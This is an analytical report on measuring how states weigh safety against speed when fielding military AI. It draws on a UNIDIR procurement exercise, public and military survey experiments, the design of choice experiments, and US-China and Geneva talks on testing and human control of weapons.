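UNIDIR tried something like this in 2025 at its five regional consultations, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. According to Afina, participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: an electronic warfare system to jam the enemy's radio, radar and infrared signals; a swarm of uncrewed stealth vehicles to track the enemy's smuggling; and a decision-support system to upgrade existing battle-management software.

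For each purchase, every participant chose three of ten assurance measures. Two were repeated reviews during service, one of legality and one of performance, and a third was regular audits by an independent body. Three others gave the buyer full control of maintenance (including retraining), full control of decommissioning, or access to the training data and test records from before the sale. The remaining four were tools for investigating incidents, a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable, a duty to disclose new vulnerabilities, and a backdoor that let the supplier look for such vulnerabilities.

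Attendance varied, so Afina converted the votes into shares of each region's total. The table shows some of the most informative results.

| Purchase and measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support: independent audits | 2.3% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Decision support: control of maintenance | 14.7% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 14.7% |
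| Decision support: repeated legal reviews | 17.1% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Electronic warfare: repeated legal reviews | 13.3% | 14.7% | 23.3% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Electronic warfare: information from before the sale | 20.7% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Swarm: supplier's duty of reliability | 22.7% | 23.9% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Each participant had three votes to spread over different measures, so no measure could get more than a third of all votes. A share of 16% therefore means that about half the participants chose that measure.

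Participants from different regions disagreed most visibly about whom to trust with the system after the sale. About half of those from Europe and North America wanted independent audits of decision-support software, while almost none from Asia-Pacific did. Those from Africa and from West Asia and the Middle East were much keener to take over maintenance from the supplier.

In West Asia and the Middle East, some participants linked this preference to the large share of military research that government agencies do there. They wanted the state to keep authority over the system and its data, and worried that outsiders could interfere with the system or exploit its weaknesses, especially near sensitive borders. Afina suggests that Europeans and North Americans may be more open to outside reviewers because of existing practice and the way their governments work with private firms.

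Many participants worried that outside auditors would see secrets. They suggested vetting the auditors carefully, or giving the job to a parliamentary body or another part of government. A low vote for independent audits could therefore reflect a fear of leaks, and a government with that fear might still want someone other than the developers to test the system.

About half the participants in every region chose legal reviews for decision-support software. Several said that these systems needed repeated legal review because they could directly affect civilians. In West Asia and the Middle East, legal reviews received only 3% of the votes for electronic warfare but 17.6% for decision support. This is fairly good evidence that the kind of system affected people's choices, because largely the same people voted on both.

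### What about 117 voters can tell us

Afina doesn't publish the number of voters, but the percentages allow an estimate. Europe and North America's shares for electronic warfare are all multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 3.3%, 6.7% and 23.3%, which points to 30 votes, or ten people with three votes each. The same reasoning gives these inferred totals:

| Region | Votes on electronic warfare (inferred) | People (inferred) |
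|---|---|---|
| Africa | 135 | about 45 |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | about 32 |
| Europe and North America | 30 | about 10 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 | about 8 |
| West Asia and Middle East | 66 | about 22 |

Larger totals would also fit, but only if all the counts in a column shared a common factor, which is unlikely. If the estimates are right, the 16.1% for independent audits was five votes and the 1.1% from Asia-Pacific was one vote.

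With so few people, regions would show some differences even if their officials held the same mix of views. One way to measure the gap between two regions is to add up the differences between their shares for all ten measures and halve the total. This gives the percentage of one region's votes that would have to move to other measures for its shares to match the other region's. For electronic warfare, the Europe and North America group differs from the West Asia and Middle East group by about 35 points. If the two groups had drawn their 30 and 66 votes at random from the same pool, the gap would still average roughly 24 points.

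A standard chi-squared test gives about a 2% chance of differences this large if the two groups had the same preferences. But the test assumes independent votes, and participants had discussed the measures in groups before voting. Colleagues from the same delegation probably thought alike too. If such influences halved the amount of independent information, chance alone would produce a gap of about 34 points, almost as large as the one UNIDIR found. The regional differences are suggestive, but confirming them would require a larger exercise.

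Some of Afina's summary also conflicts with the annexed data. She writes that, for electronic warfare, pre-sale information, control of maintenance and the supplier's duty of reliability together took a substantial share of votes in every region. But Latin America and the Caribbean gave pre-sale information no votes, and Europe and North America gave the three measures a combined 23.3%, less than the 30% expected from random voting. Europe and North America also gave independent audits of electronic warfare 13.3%, as much as the duty of reliability, although she writes that no region gave audits a significant share. For decision support, the column for Europe and North America adds up to 93.4%, so two votes seem to be missing.

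Even a perfect count would not show how much the participants cared about safety. An official who would refuse to buy anything without all ten measures and one who thought all ten a waste of time would each have had three votes. The shares must also add up to 100%, so a region can give a measure a low share just because it found others more urgent. The measures had no stated price, and everyone had the same two-month deadline. An official who wanted four more months of testing had no way to say so, although a comparison of safety sensitivity needs to capture that preference.

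The results also don't show the positions of states. The Europe and North America group, apparently ten people, represented a region that includes both the United States and the European governments it disagreed with over military AI a few months later. Not every voter was an official, because some participants came from industry, academia and civil society. Participants in Seoul also had a different task, buying a swarm of sea vehicles while everyone else bought aircraft. The results only indicate the priorities people expressed, which is how Afina presents them.

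### How the public responds to testing and error rates

Survey experiments can use much larger samples and change one fact at a time. Most have sampled the public, whose opinions may differ a good deal from those of the people who buy weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people use advice from AI by asking about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Britain) to identify ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, respondents received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

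The study tested who was prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Learning about AI seems to make people more willing to follow a machine at first, then less willing as they learn more.

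The claim that an AI had been extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer on its advice, a surprisingly small effect. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI more than average. This suggests that most of the public distinguishes little between tested and untested systems, at least without figures.

People respond much more strongly to error rates. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, described a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria to 999 American adults. The commander could send either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose its own. When given no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

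Other respondents read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the two were equally accurate, the odds of preferring the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly less accurate, the odds rose about another tenfold. These ratios imply that support for the autonomous drone rose from 7% to roughly 13%, and then to around 60%. Making the piloted drone much less accurate added little. Telling respondents that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths had no detectable effect.

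A separate survey of 300 Americans explains part of the initial reluctance. On average, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. In the earlier stopping model, many of them were assuming a high p0 for autonomous weapons, so correct information about accuracy could change their minds without changing how much they cared about civilians. Expected accuracy doesn't explain all of the reluctance, though, since people who thought the two drones equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one.

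*Mind over Metal*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

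The similar reaction to risk is closer to what we want to measure than the level of support, because a person can approve of autonomous weapons in general and still demand that they make few mistakes. Higher approval in China might only mean that people there feel better about AI as a whole. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines that connection in nine countries. So these results don't support the idea that people in authoritarian states care less about errors, though they don't show what Chinese officers would accept.

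### Cadets and serving officers

Military personnel can answer quite differently from civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The amount of testing made hardly any difference to the matched civilians.

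In the easier rounds, when an AI contradicted their first answer, the cadets also switched to a wrong answer less often than the civilians did (3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0%). But both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Training may have taught the cadets to notice evidence of testing without making them more willing to accept good advice.

Timing may also have contributed to the gap, since the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Even so, their comparison is a reason to be wary of using public opinion to estimate how a military would treat assurance.

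A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a more realistic test, a replica of a targeting system in use. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the software's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

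This result and the reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. The experiment tested how individuals weigh a recommendation, whereas the officers described a routine that their army had approved. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that an army can cause harm by instructing its staff to trust software more than it deserves, even if no individual is biased. A survey of operators would miss the decision to give such an instruction, so researchers also need to question the people who write the procedures.

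The closest precedent for asking officials to choose is a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, the nine features covered how a military used the AI, with what results and under what oversight.

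Officers trusted AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left humans some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. International oversight also increased their trust, though their government has since objected to UN involvement in military AI. Lushenko cites research that found senior British officers relied on largely the same considerations.

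However, an officer may trust a precise system more than a crude one and still refuse to wait an extra week for it. To measure safety sensitivity, an experiment has to make officers choose whether to give up time or money for greater safety.

### Putting a price on a lower failure rate

In what economists call a discrete choice experiment, researchers might show an official two drones that do the same job and ask which one the army should field. Drone A fails on 6% of missions and is ready now. Drone B fails on 3% but takes four more months. The official then chooses between another pair with different figures, and so on for eight or ten pairs.

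Researchers can summarise the choices by giving each drone a score. Say that the scores that best fit the answers fall by 0.30 for each percentage point of failure and by 0.15 for each month of delay. In the usual model, if B's score is higher than A's by x, the share of officials who choose B is:

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Drone B gains 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 from its lower failure rate and loses 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 from the delay. That puts it ahead by 0.30, so about 57% of officials would choose it. If B took six months instead of four, the gain and the loss would cancel out and officials would split evenly. They are therefore willing to wait six months to remove three points of failure:

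delay accepted per percentage point = 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 months

This is a direct estimate of safety sensitivity, measured in time. It can also be used in the stopping model, where the baseline state would accept one month of delay for each point. A state that accepted two months, with the same tests and the same untested failure rate of 20%, would test for six months instead of 4.6 and field the system with a 1% chance of failure.

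Only the ratio of the coefficients can be compared between countries. If officials elsewhere had coefficients of 0.60 and 0.30, they would also accept two months per point. Their larger coefficients would mean that they answered more consistently, perhaps because they considered the questions more carefully, not that they cared more about safety.

Adding a price helps to separate haste from indifference, like the earlier offer of a safety device that caused no delay. In these invented results, the officials also choose between drones with different prices:

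| Officials | Score lost per point of failure | Per month of delay | Per 1% on the price | Delay accepted per point | Extra price accepted per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2 months | 10% |
| In a hurry | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.03 | Half a month | 10% |
| Less concerned about failure | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Half a month | 2.5% |

The last two groups would accept equally short delays, but the officials in a hurry would still pay four times as much to remove a point of failure. The scenario should state the officials' budget.

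Researchers can also vary the urgency, for example by telling a random half of the officials that their country is at peace and the other half that drones are attacking its soldiers every day. If the first group accepts two months of delay per point and the second accepts half a month, the difference shows how much urgency changes their decisions. If officials from two countries face the same imaginary threat and still accept very different delays, their countries' real circumstances are less likely to explain the difference.

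The questionnaire needs to list misses, harm to a military's own people and harm to civilians separately, with much lower figures for civilian harm than for misses. Officials will probably find "3 in 1,000 missions" easier to picture than "0.3%".

Another line could state who measured the failure rate. Suppose a drone scores 0.45 higher when the figure comes from an independent laboratory than when the same figure comes from the manufacturer. If each month of delay lowers the score by 0.15, officials would accept a delay of up to three months to have the manufacturer's figure independently confirmed. This design would measure how much officials value independent audits, whereas UNIDIR's participants could only say whether these were among their top three measures.

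Officials also need the option to field neither drone. Otherwise someone who finds both unacceptable has to choose the less bad one, and the researchers will wrongly record that this person would field it.

If 100 officials each make eight choices between drones that typically differ by about three percentage points in failure rate and four months in delay, an estimate of two months per point would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6 months. With 20 officials, the interval would be roughly 0.6 to 3.4 months. A hundred officials per country would be enough to distinguish two months from half a month, but not reliably from three. Because one official's answers tend to resemble each other, a careful study would include more than that.

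### Reaching officials who decide

Military colleges are the easiest place to find respondents. Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets through a compulsory course at West Point. The course director emailed all 529 students and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and about 45% finished the survey. Researchers could find people closer to real purchasing decisions at colleges that train senior officers. Serving politicians may also be willing to take part, since Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed British parliamentarians for a 2024 article on nuclear and chemical strikes, listed in IFSH's *Publications by Dr Ondřej Rosendorf*.

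Offices within one state can disagree, so researchers should report separate results for testers, operational commanders and the officials who approve fielding. They should give most attention to the results for whoever makes the final decision.

Officials in China and Russia would be the hardest to survey. Polling companies have surveyed ordinary citizens in both countries, but a foreign team is unlikely to get permission to ask serving officers which weapons they would field. Chinese or Russian researchers could run the same questionnaire and publish only the ratios, but outsiders would then have to trust the sample. If only the more open governments take part, the study will have no data from the states that others most want to understand.

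### Candour and translation

Lushenko warns that the wish to give acceptable answers is likely to be strong in the military, because leaders set the culture their subordinates work in. An American officer in 2026 might think it wise to favour speed, and a British one might feel obliged to favour assurance. The survey would then measure official policy again rather than the officers' own views.

When officials choose between drones that differ in several ways, the approved answer is less obvious than when they are asked directly about safety. Anonymity also reduces the pressure to give that answer. For a sensitive question, researchers can use a list experiment. Half the officials read four harmless statements, and the other half read the same four plus "My superiors expect me to field systems before testing is complete". Each official reports only how many statements are true. If the averages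 are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of the second group agreed with the extra statement, and nobody can tell which officials did.

That protection requires a large sample. With 50 officials in each half, the 40% estimate could easily be wrong by 40 points in either direction. Governments might also coach their officials if they expected rivals to use the results, which is a reason to gather the answers before anyone proposes to negotiate over them.

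Translation can itself create differences in officials' answers. Chinese and Russian commonly use a single word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) for both safety and security. An official asked in Chinese whether an AI system is safe might think about hackers, while a British official thinks about accidents. Describing an event, such as a drone striking a civilian bus, avoids most of this ambiguity. Researchers can also have one translator translate the questionnaire and another translate it back, to see what changed.

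Officials picture different things even when a scenario is perfectly translated. An Estonian officer and a Portuguese one may imagine very different dangers when they read that a hostile neighbour is massing troops, and this may affect how long each would wait before fielding a system. Researchers should state the expected losses for each month of delay. They can also ask officials afterwards how much danger they imagined and whether they believed the stated failure rates.

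The answers would be more convincing if they predicted real behaviour. Researchers could survey officials shortly before they decide on a purchase, then compare the delay those officials said they would accept with the delay they allowed once the test results came in.

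## Using measured differences in talks between states

Governments could use measurements of how states trade safety against speed in three kinds of talks. Allies could decide whose test results to accept and which systems may operate together. Rivals could replace worst-case guesses about each other and look for failures that both fear. Larger groups of states could agree on a minimum standard of testing that poorly equipped members can meet. The three ways of measuring are not equally useful in each setting:

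| Measurement | Between allies | Between rivals | Among many states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Show which national approvals are roughly equivalent | A safe first exchange, since the texts are already public | The best starting point, because almost any state can supply them |
| Test and accident records | The best evidence, if allies share them in confidence | Realistic only for totals and for incidents both sides saw | Too few states keep them or would release them |
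| Officials' choices | Help explain why an ally tests less | Could show which failures both sides fear | Show what help less equipped states want |

### Allies that share tests

Suppose three allies buy the same loitering munition, and each wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the munitions will fail. An ally relying only on its own tests needs 299 firings without a failure. If the three accept each other's results, they can split those firings, at about 100 each. At the price of Germany's drones, this cuts each ally's cost from about €37 million to about €12 million.

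This works only if all three use the same version of the software in similar conditions. An ally that expects to fight in snow should not count firings over a Spanish plain in full. If it counts its partners' 200 firings at 60% of the value of its own, they are equivalent to 120, and it must still carry out 179 itself.

Allies also need to know what a partner's approval means before they link two systems. Suppose one ally's drone finds targets and fails on 2% of missions, while another's munition strikes those targets and fails on 16%. If the failures are independent, the linked systems fail on 17.7% of missions (1 − 0.98 × 0.84). Halving the drone's failure rate would reduce this only to 16.8%, while halving the munition's would reduce it to 9.8%. The first ally would therefore gain more by helping its partner test the munition than by testing its own drone further.

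What help to offer depends on why the partner tests so little. Test records would show the 16% but not the reason for it, which a survey of officials could help find. If the partner is in a hurry, the careful ally could lend it an older system to use while it tests the new one. If the partner has weak laboratories, it needs a test range or experts. None of this would help much if the partner gives little weight to civilian harm, and the careful ally might then refuse to let the partner use its software to find targets near towns.

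### Rivals that guess the worst

Rivals won't exchange test records so freely, but even a rough idea of each other's practice could be valuable. In the earlier invented example, two states each underestimated the other's testing by a month, and both tested for 2.9 months instead of 4.6. If they could reduce that error to about a week, they would settle at 3.7 months, and the failure probability at fielding would fall from 4.7% to 3.2%. Just over half of the lost testing time would still be missing, because each state reacts to the other's reaction.

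In the race models, rivals that learn they have nearly equal capabilities may take more risks. Learning that a rival tests carefully should make a state take fewer. Talks could therefore cover how each side tests, who approves a system and what happens after an update, but leave out how well the weapons perform.

Rivals also need to choose which failures to discuss. In these invented survey results, officials from two states say how long they would delay a drone to halve the chance of each failure:

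| Failure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| The drone misses its target | 1 month | 2 months |
| The drone strikes foreign civilians | 3 months | Half a month |
| The drone fires on the other state's patrol in peacetime | 5 months | 4 months |

The best subject for a first meeting is the risk of a peacetime clash, because even the less worried state would wait four months to reduce it. Missed targets are a poor subject because each state wants its own drones to hit but would be happy for the other's to miss. Civilian harm matters more morally than the survey suggests, but State B has little reason to give up much to reduce it in a bilateral deal.

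### A minimum for many states

A treaty could require every state to test for, say, three months. In the stopping model, a state with good laboratories (k = 0.5) would reduce its failure probability from 20% to 4.5% in that time. A state with very weak laboratories (k = 0.05) would reduce it only to about 17%. This would lower expected harm by 2.8 units, less than the 3 units the state would lose through delay, so its government would have a reason to evade the rule.

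Requiring a set number of trials has a similar problem. Even 29 firings without a failure, enough to rule out a 10% failure rate, would cost about €3.6 million at the German price. Ten states that bought the same munition could together rule out a 1% failure rate by firing 30 each without a failure, if they agreed to keep the same software version.

A more realistic minimum might put the main duty on exporters. In UNIDIR's 2025 purchasing exercise, the votes imply that about 60% of African participants chose access to the supplier's training data and test records when buying a jammer. Relatively few states export advanced military AI, so requiring exporters to hand over test records, disclose known faults and warn of updates would help many buyers at once. Buyers would still need people who can interpret the records, and a regional laboratory could employ experts whom no single member could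 afford.

### Nuclear locks for a rival

States have shared safety ideas with dangerous rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised arming. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American approach in a public speech. The Soviet Union later had comparable controls, but it is hard to tell how much the American example contributed.

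The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines American assistance of this kind in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that political will is not enough, because the complexity of the technology affects how a state can share it. An official can convey a simple idea in a speech, but a complex system also depends on unwritten practical knowledge, which specialists need long contact and some trust to pass on.

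The United States was more reluctant with China. When China asked about the locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration declined, fearing that an answer would reveal too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began cooperating on guarding nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but the exchange ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. Ding considers contact between specialists necessary for complex technology, but in this case it also made politicians suspicious.

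The same distinction applies to military AI, where rivals can probably share many testing principles but very little hands-on testing. An American officer could explain to a Chinese officer in one sentence that test images should be kept separate from training images. But to help find the decoys that fool a Chinese target recogniser, the Americans would need access to it, and they would learn how to defeat it.

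Safety assistance can also make a rival bolder. A state may send more weapons to the front if it trusts the locks on them, or field more drones if it trusts that a stop command will work. This is a weaker objection to sharing an idea that prevents a catastrophe, such as an unauthorised nuclear launch, than to sharing one that makes an ordinary weapon more usable.

### What experts agreed on testing

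Unofficial dialogues, in which academics and former officials talk without committing their governments, have made the most progress on testing. After almost two years of discussion, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a set of 22 testing and evaluation practices in December 2024. Panwar, Li and Shanahan edited the set, and CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises it.

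The experts agreed on several points where earlier parts of this comparison found national practice weak. Test data should come from conditions close to real operations. Testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts, and check how well operators can supervise it. The longer version, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends that militaries retest a system before moving it to a different environment. They should also plan for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems.

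The most useful step for measurement would be for states to consider publishing, where security allows, the criteria they use to decide how rigorous a test must be and how severe a possible accident is. Outsiders currently lack these criteria for Britain's ethical-risk ratings and China's testing rules. If both countries released them, researchers could compare the two without seeing any test results.

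The text contains no failure rates. For weapons and critical decision-support systems that use generative AI, it calls for militaries to keep errors within "negligible limits" and to specify those limits, so two states could adopt the practice and choose very different figures. The experts also recommended "caution, pause, and review" until states gain more experience. Thirteen months later, the American Department of War told its leaders that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Specialists from rival countries agreed in the dialogue on what good testing involves, but this doesn't show that they can persuade their governments to do it.

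### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held another unofficial dialogue, on AI and national security, since October 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson, one of its American members, proposes a way to decide which dangers the American and Chinese governments should address first. She points out that the usual method, multiplying the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, lacks an accepted way to estimate the probability. Negotiators could instead count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to entering service.

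Both alternatives have gaps, because a count leaves out scenarios that nobody foresees and a technology that looks immature may enter service suddenly. States could also choose subjects for talks by surveying officials about what they would give up to avoid each failure. A survey can't supply the missing probabilities either, but it would identify subjects on which both sides might make concessions.

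Other members of the dialogue responded with more practical ideas. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests that militaries log cases where an AI system's decision differs significantly from what they expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wants the two countries to agree on a list of failure types and to exchange testing principles and documentation, but "not code". He also suggests that each country give notice of peacetime drone-swarm exercises and report the safety lessons afterwards.

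These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce mistrust and accidental conflict. They would also improve measurement. Militaries now define accidents differently, and if two of them sorted their failures into the same categories, outsiders could compare even a few published totals much more fairly.

Kahl acknowledges a serious obstacle, which is that nobody can easily tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and the access needed to check might expose weaknesses or help spies. The published exchange is a set of separate comments, not a joint plan. Its main achievement is to give officials specific proposals that American and Chinese experts have already discussed.

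### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had more authority because two presidents made it. Xiao Qian, another Chinese member of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, considers it a valuable precedent because it shows that the two countries can agree on a question of survival even while they distrust each other.

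But the statement covered only one decision and included no way to check compliance. A president could personally decide to launch based on software that had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles. Both governments could comply while accepting very different error rates in their warning systems. Kahl therefore proposes a further pledge that neither government will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

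Writing about human control of weapons generally, Sun argues that the human role in many systems is often little more than formal approval, and that states need to show that their operators can really intervene. Researchers could measure this by putting deliberate errors into an exercise and counting how many the operators catch. Operators who approve whatever appears on the screen would catch none, even though the system formally has a human in control.

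### Official talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit there ended without a formal AI agreement. However, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed the arrangement a day later, according to *U.S. And China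 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would deal with how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 22 practices had already listed much of what such a channel needs. Governments would have to settle which incidents require an investigation, who carries it out, how to protect secrets and how much to disclose.

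Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second is much narrower. A person could order an attack by 200 drones and let each one choose a vehicle to hit. That would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

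So far, the two governments have agreed to talk, to set up a channel and to keep humans involved in some decisions. Their announcements don't mention standards for testing weapons. The closest topic is how to assess models before deployment, because militaries also buy commercial models. But a finance minister and trade officials lead much of this work, and they don't decide when an army accepts a drone. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

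### Testing in the Geneva negotiations

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment and mitigation part of the design, development, testing and deployment of such weapons. The negotiators' report that year also listed reliability and predictability among the characteristics needing further clarification. Neither text set an acceptable failure rate or a required number of trials.

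Predictability means how well people can foresee what a weapon will do, and a weapon can be fairly reliable without being predictable. Suppose two drones each fail on 5% of missions. One fails only in fog, which affects a fifth of its missions, and it fails on a quarter of those. Its army can avoid the failures by not flying it in fog. The other drone fails at random, so keeping it out of certain weather would not help. In 2023 the negotiators called for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of operations where necessary to comply with the laws of war. Such limits protect people better when testers know the conditions in which a weapon is likely to fail.

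The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not turn these ideas into binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on limiting machines that kill without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by year's end. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to their opposition.

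The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each had just a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time. A technical minimum for testing might attract fewer objections than a ban, and states that refuse to give up autonomous weapons could still accept a duty to retest them after updates. But the United States has cut its testing office and rejects UN control of AI, so agreement on even a testing minimum seems difficult before 2028. A group of willing exporters could adopt the same minimum sooner, though it would cover fewer weapons without the main military powers.

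### Test data could expose weaknesses

The officials who run test ranges are likely to object that their data would help an enemy. An enemy who learned that a drone fails in smoke, for example, could burn tyres to stop it. Chow's article gives this worry some support, because former American officials recommend the talks partly for what they would reveal about China's vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that recommendation too.

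States can reduce the risk by sharing procedures instead of results. They can also have a trusted laboratory report only whether a system met a standard, or release the data after the system has left service. Data on peacetime safety failures are usually less sensitive than hit rates. Some risk remains, since anyone who sees which conditions a military tests can guess which ones it ignores. Allies may accept that risk for a system they operate together, but rivals have good reason to keep detailed records secret.

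### States could misreport

A government that tests carelessly can still publish careful rules or coach its officials before a survey. A report is informative only to the extent that careful states are more willing than careless ones to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival tests carefully. If careful and careless states are equally likely to publish a set of principles, the estimate stays at 50% when the rival publishes one. If 80% of careful states but only 20% of careless ones would release a detailed account of an accident, the estimate rises to 80% when the rival releases one.

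Talks should therefore favour statements that are hard to fake. Kahl's proposed report after a drone exercise is a good candidate, because the other side may have watched by satellite or radar. If three drones crashed and the report mentions one, the omission will damage the reporting state's credibility. This check covers only visible failures, so it would miss software that picked the wrong target in a simulator. Confidence-building measures can reduce uncertainty, but no one should treat them as verification.

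### Bad news could justify haste

If a measurement confirms that a rival is careless, officials who already want to move faster could argue that caution is futile. They might sincerely believe this, since a rival that skips tests may well field its system first.

Such a finding could still be better than what they had assumed, since Black and colleagues give evidence that rivals tend to overstate each other's progress. An official who believes that a rival tests for one month and learns that it tests for two will be mildly reassured, even if two months is too short. What the rival neglects also matters. If its drones often miss, it has a worse weapon because of its haste, and copying it would be foolish. But a rival that neglects only the safety of civilians may have gained some speed with little loss of military effectiveness, which makes the argument for haste harder to rebut on military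 grounds.

Private talks make it easier for a state to respond to a measured difference by making a request instead of racing its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and their naval officers then met every year to review dangerous encounters. Neither side had to accuse the other in public to get a complaint heard. Similar meetings on AI incidents would suit the United States and China better than a published judgment of which is more careless. The meetings still might not restrain a government that wants to use the measurements as an excuse to race, which seems to be the most serious risk of measuring rivals.

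### Rankings could shame instead of informing

A league table would attract more attention than a technical report. Some governments might improve their rules to climb it, but others might stop publishing information. It would also put some state last even if all were equally careful and their records differed only by chance. Less equipped states would probably do badly on any measure of testing capacity, and could reasonably complain that they ranked low for lack of money rather than lack of concern.

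Researchers could send each government its own results before publication and report separate figures for civilian harm, harm to a military's own people and the risk of escalation. Where information is missing, they could publish a range, such as India's possible score of 1 to 11 on the six questions about national rules. India could narrow that range by publishing more of its framework, which might also show that its rules are stricter than Britain's.
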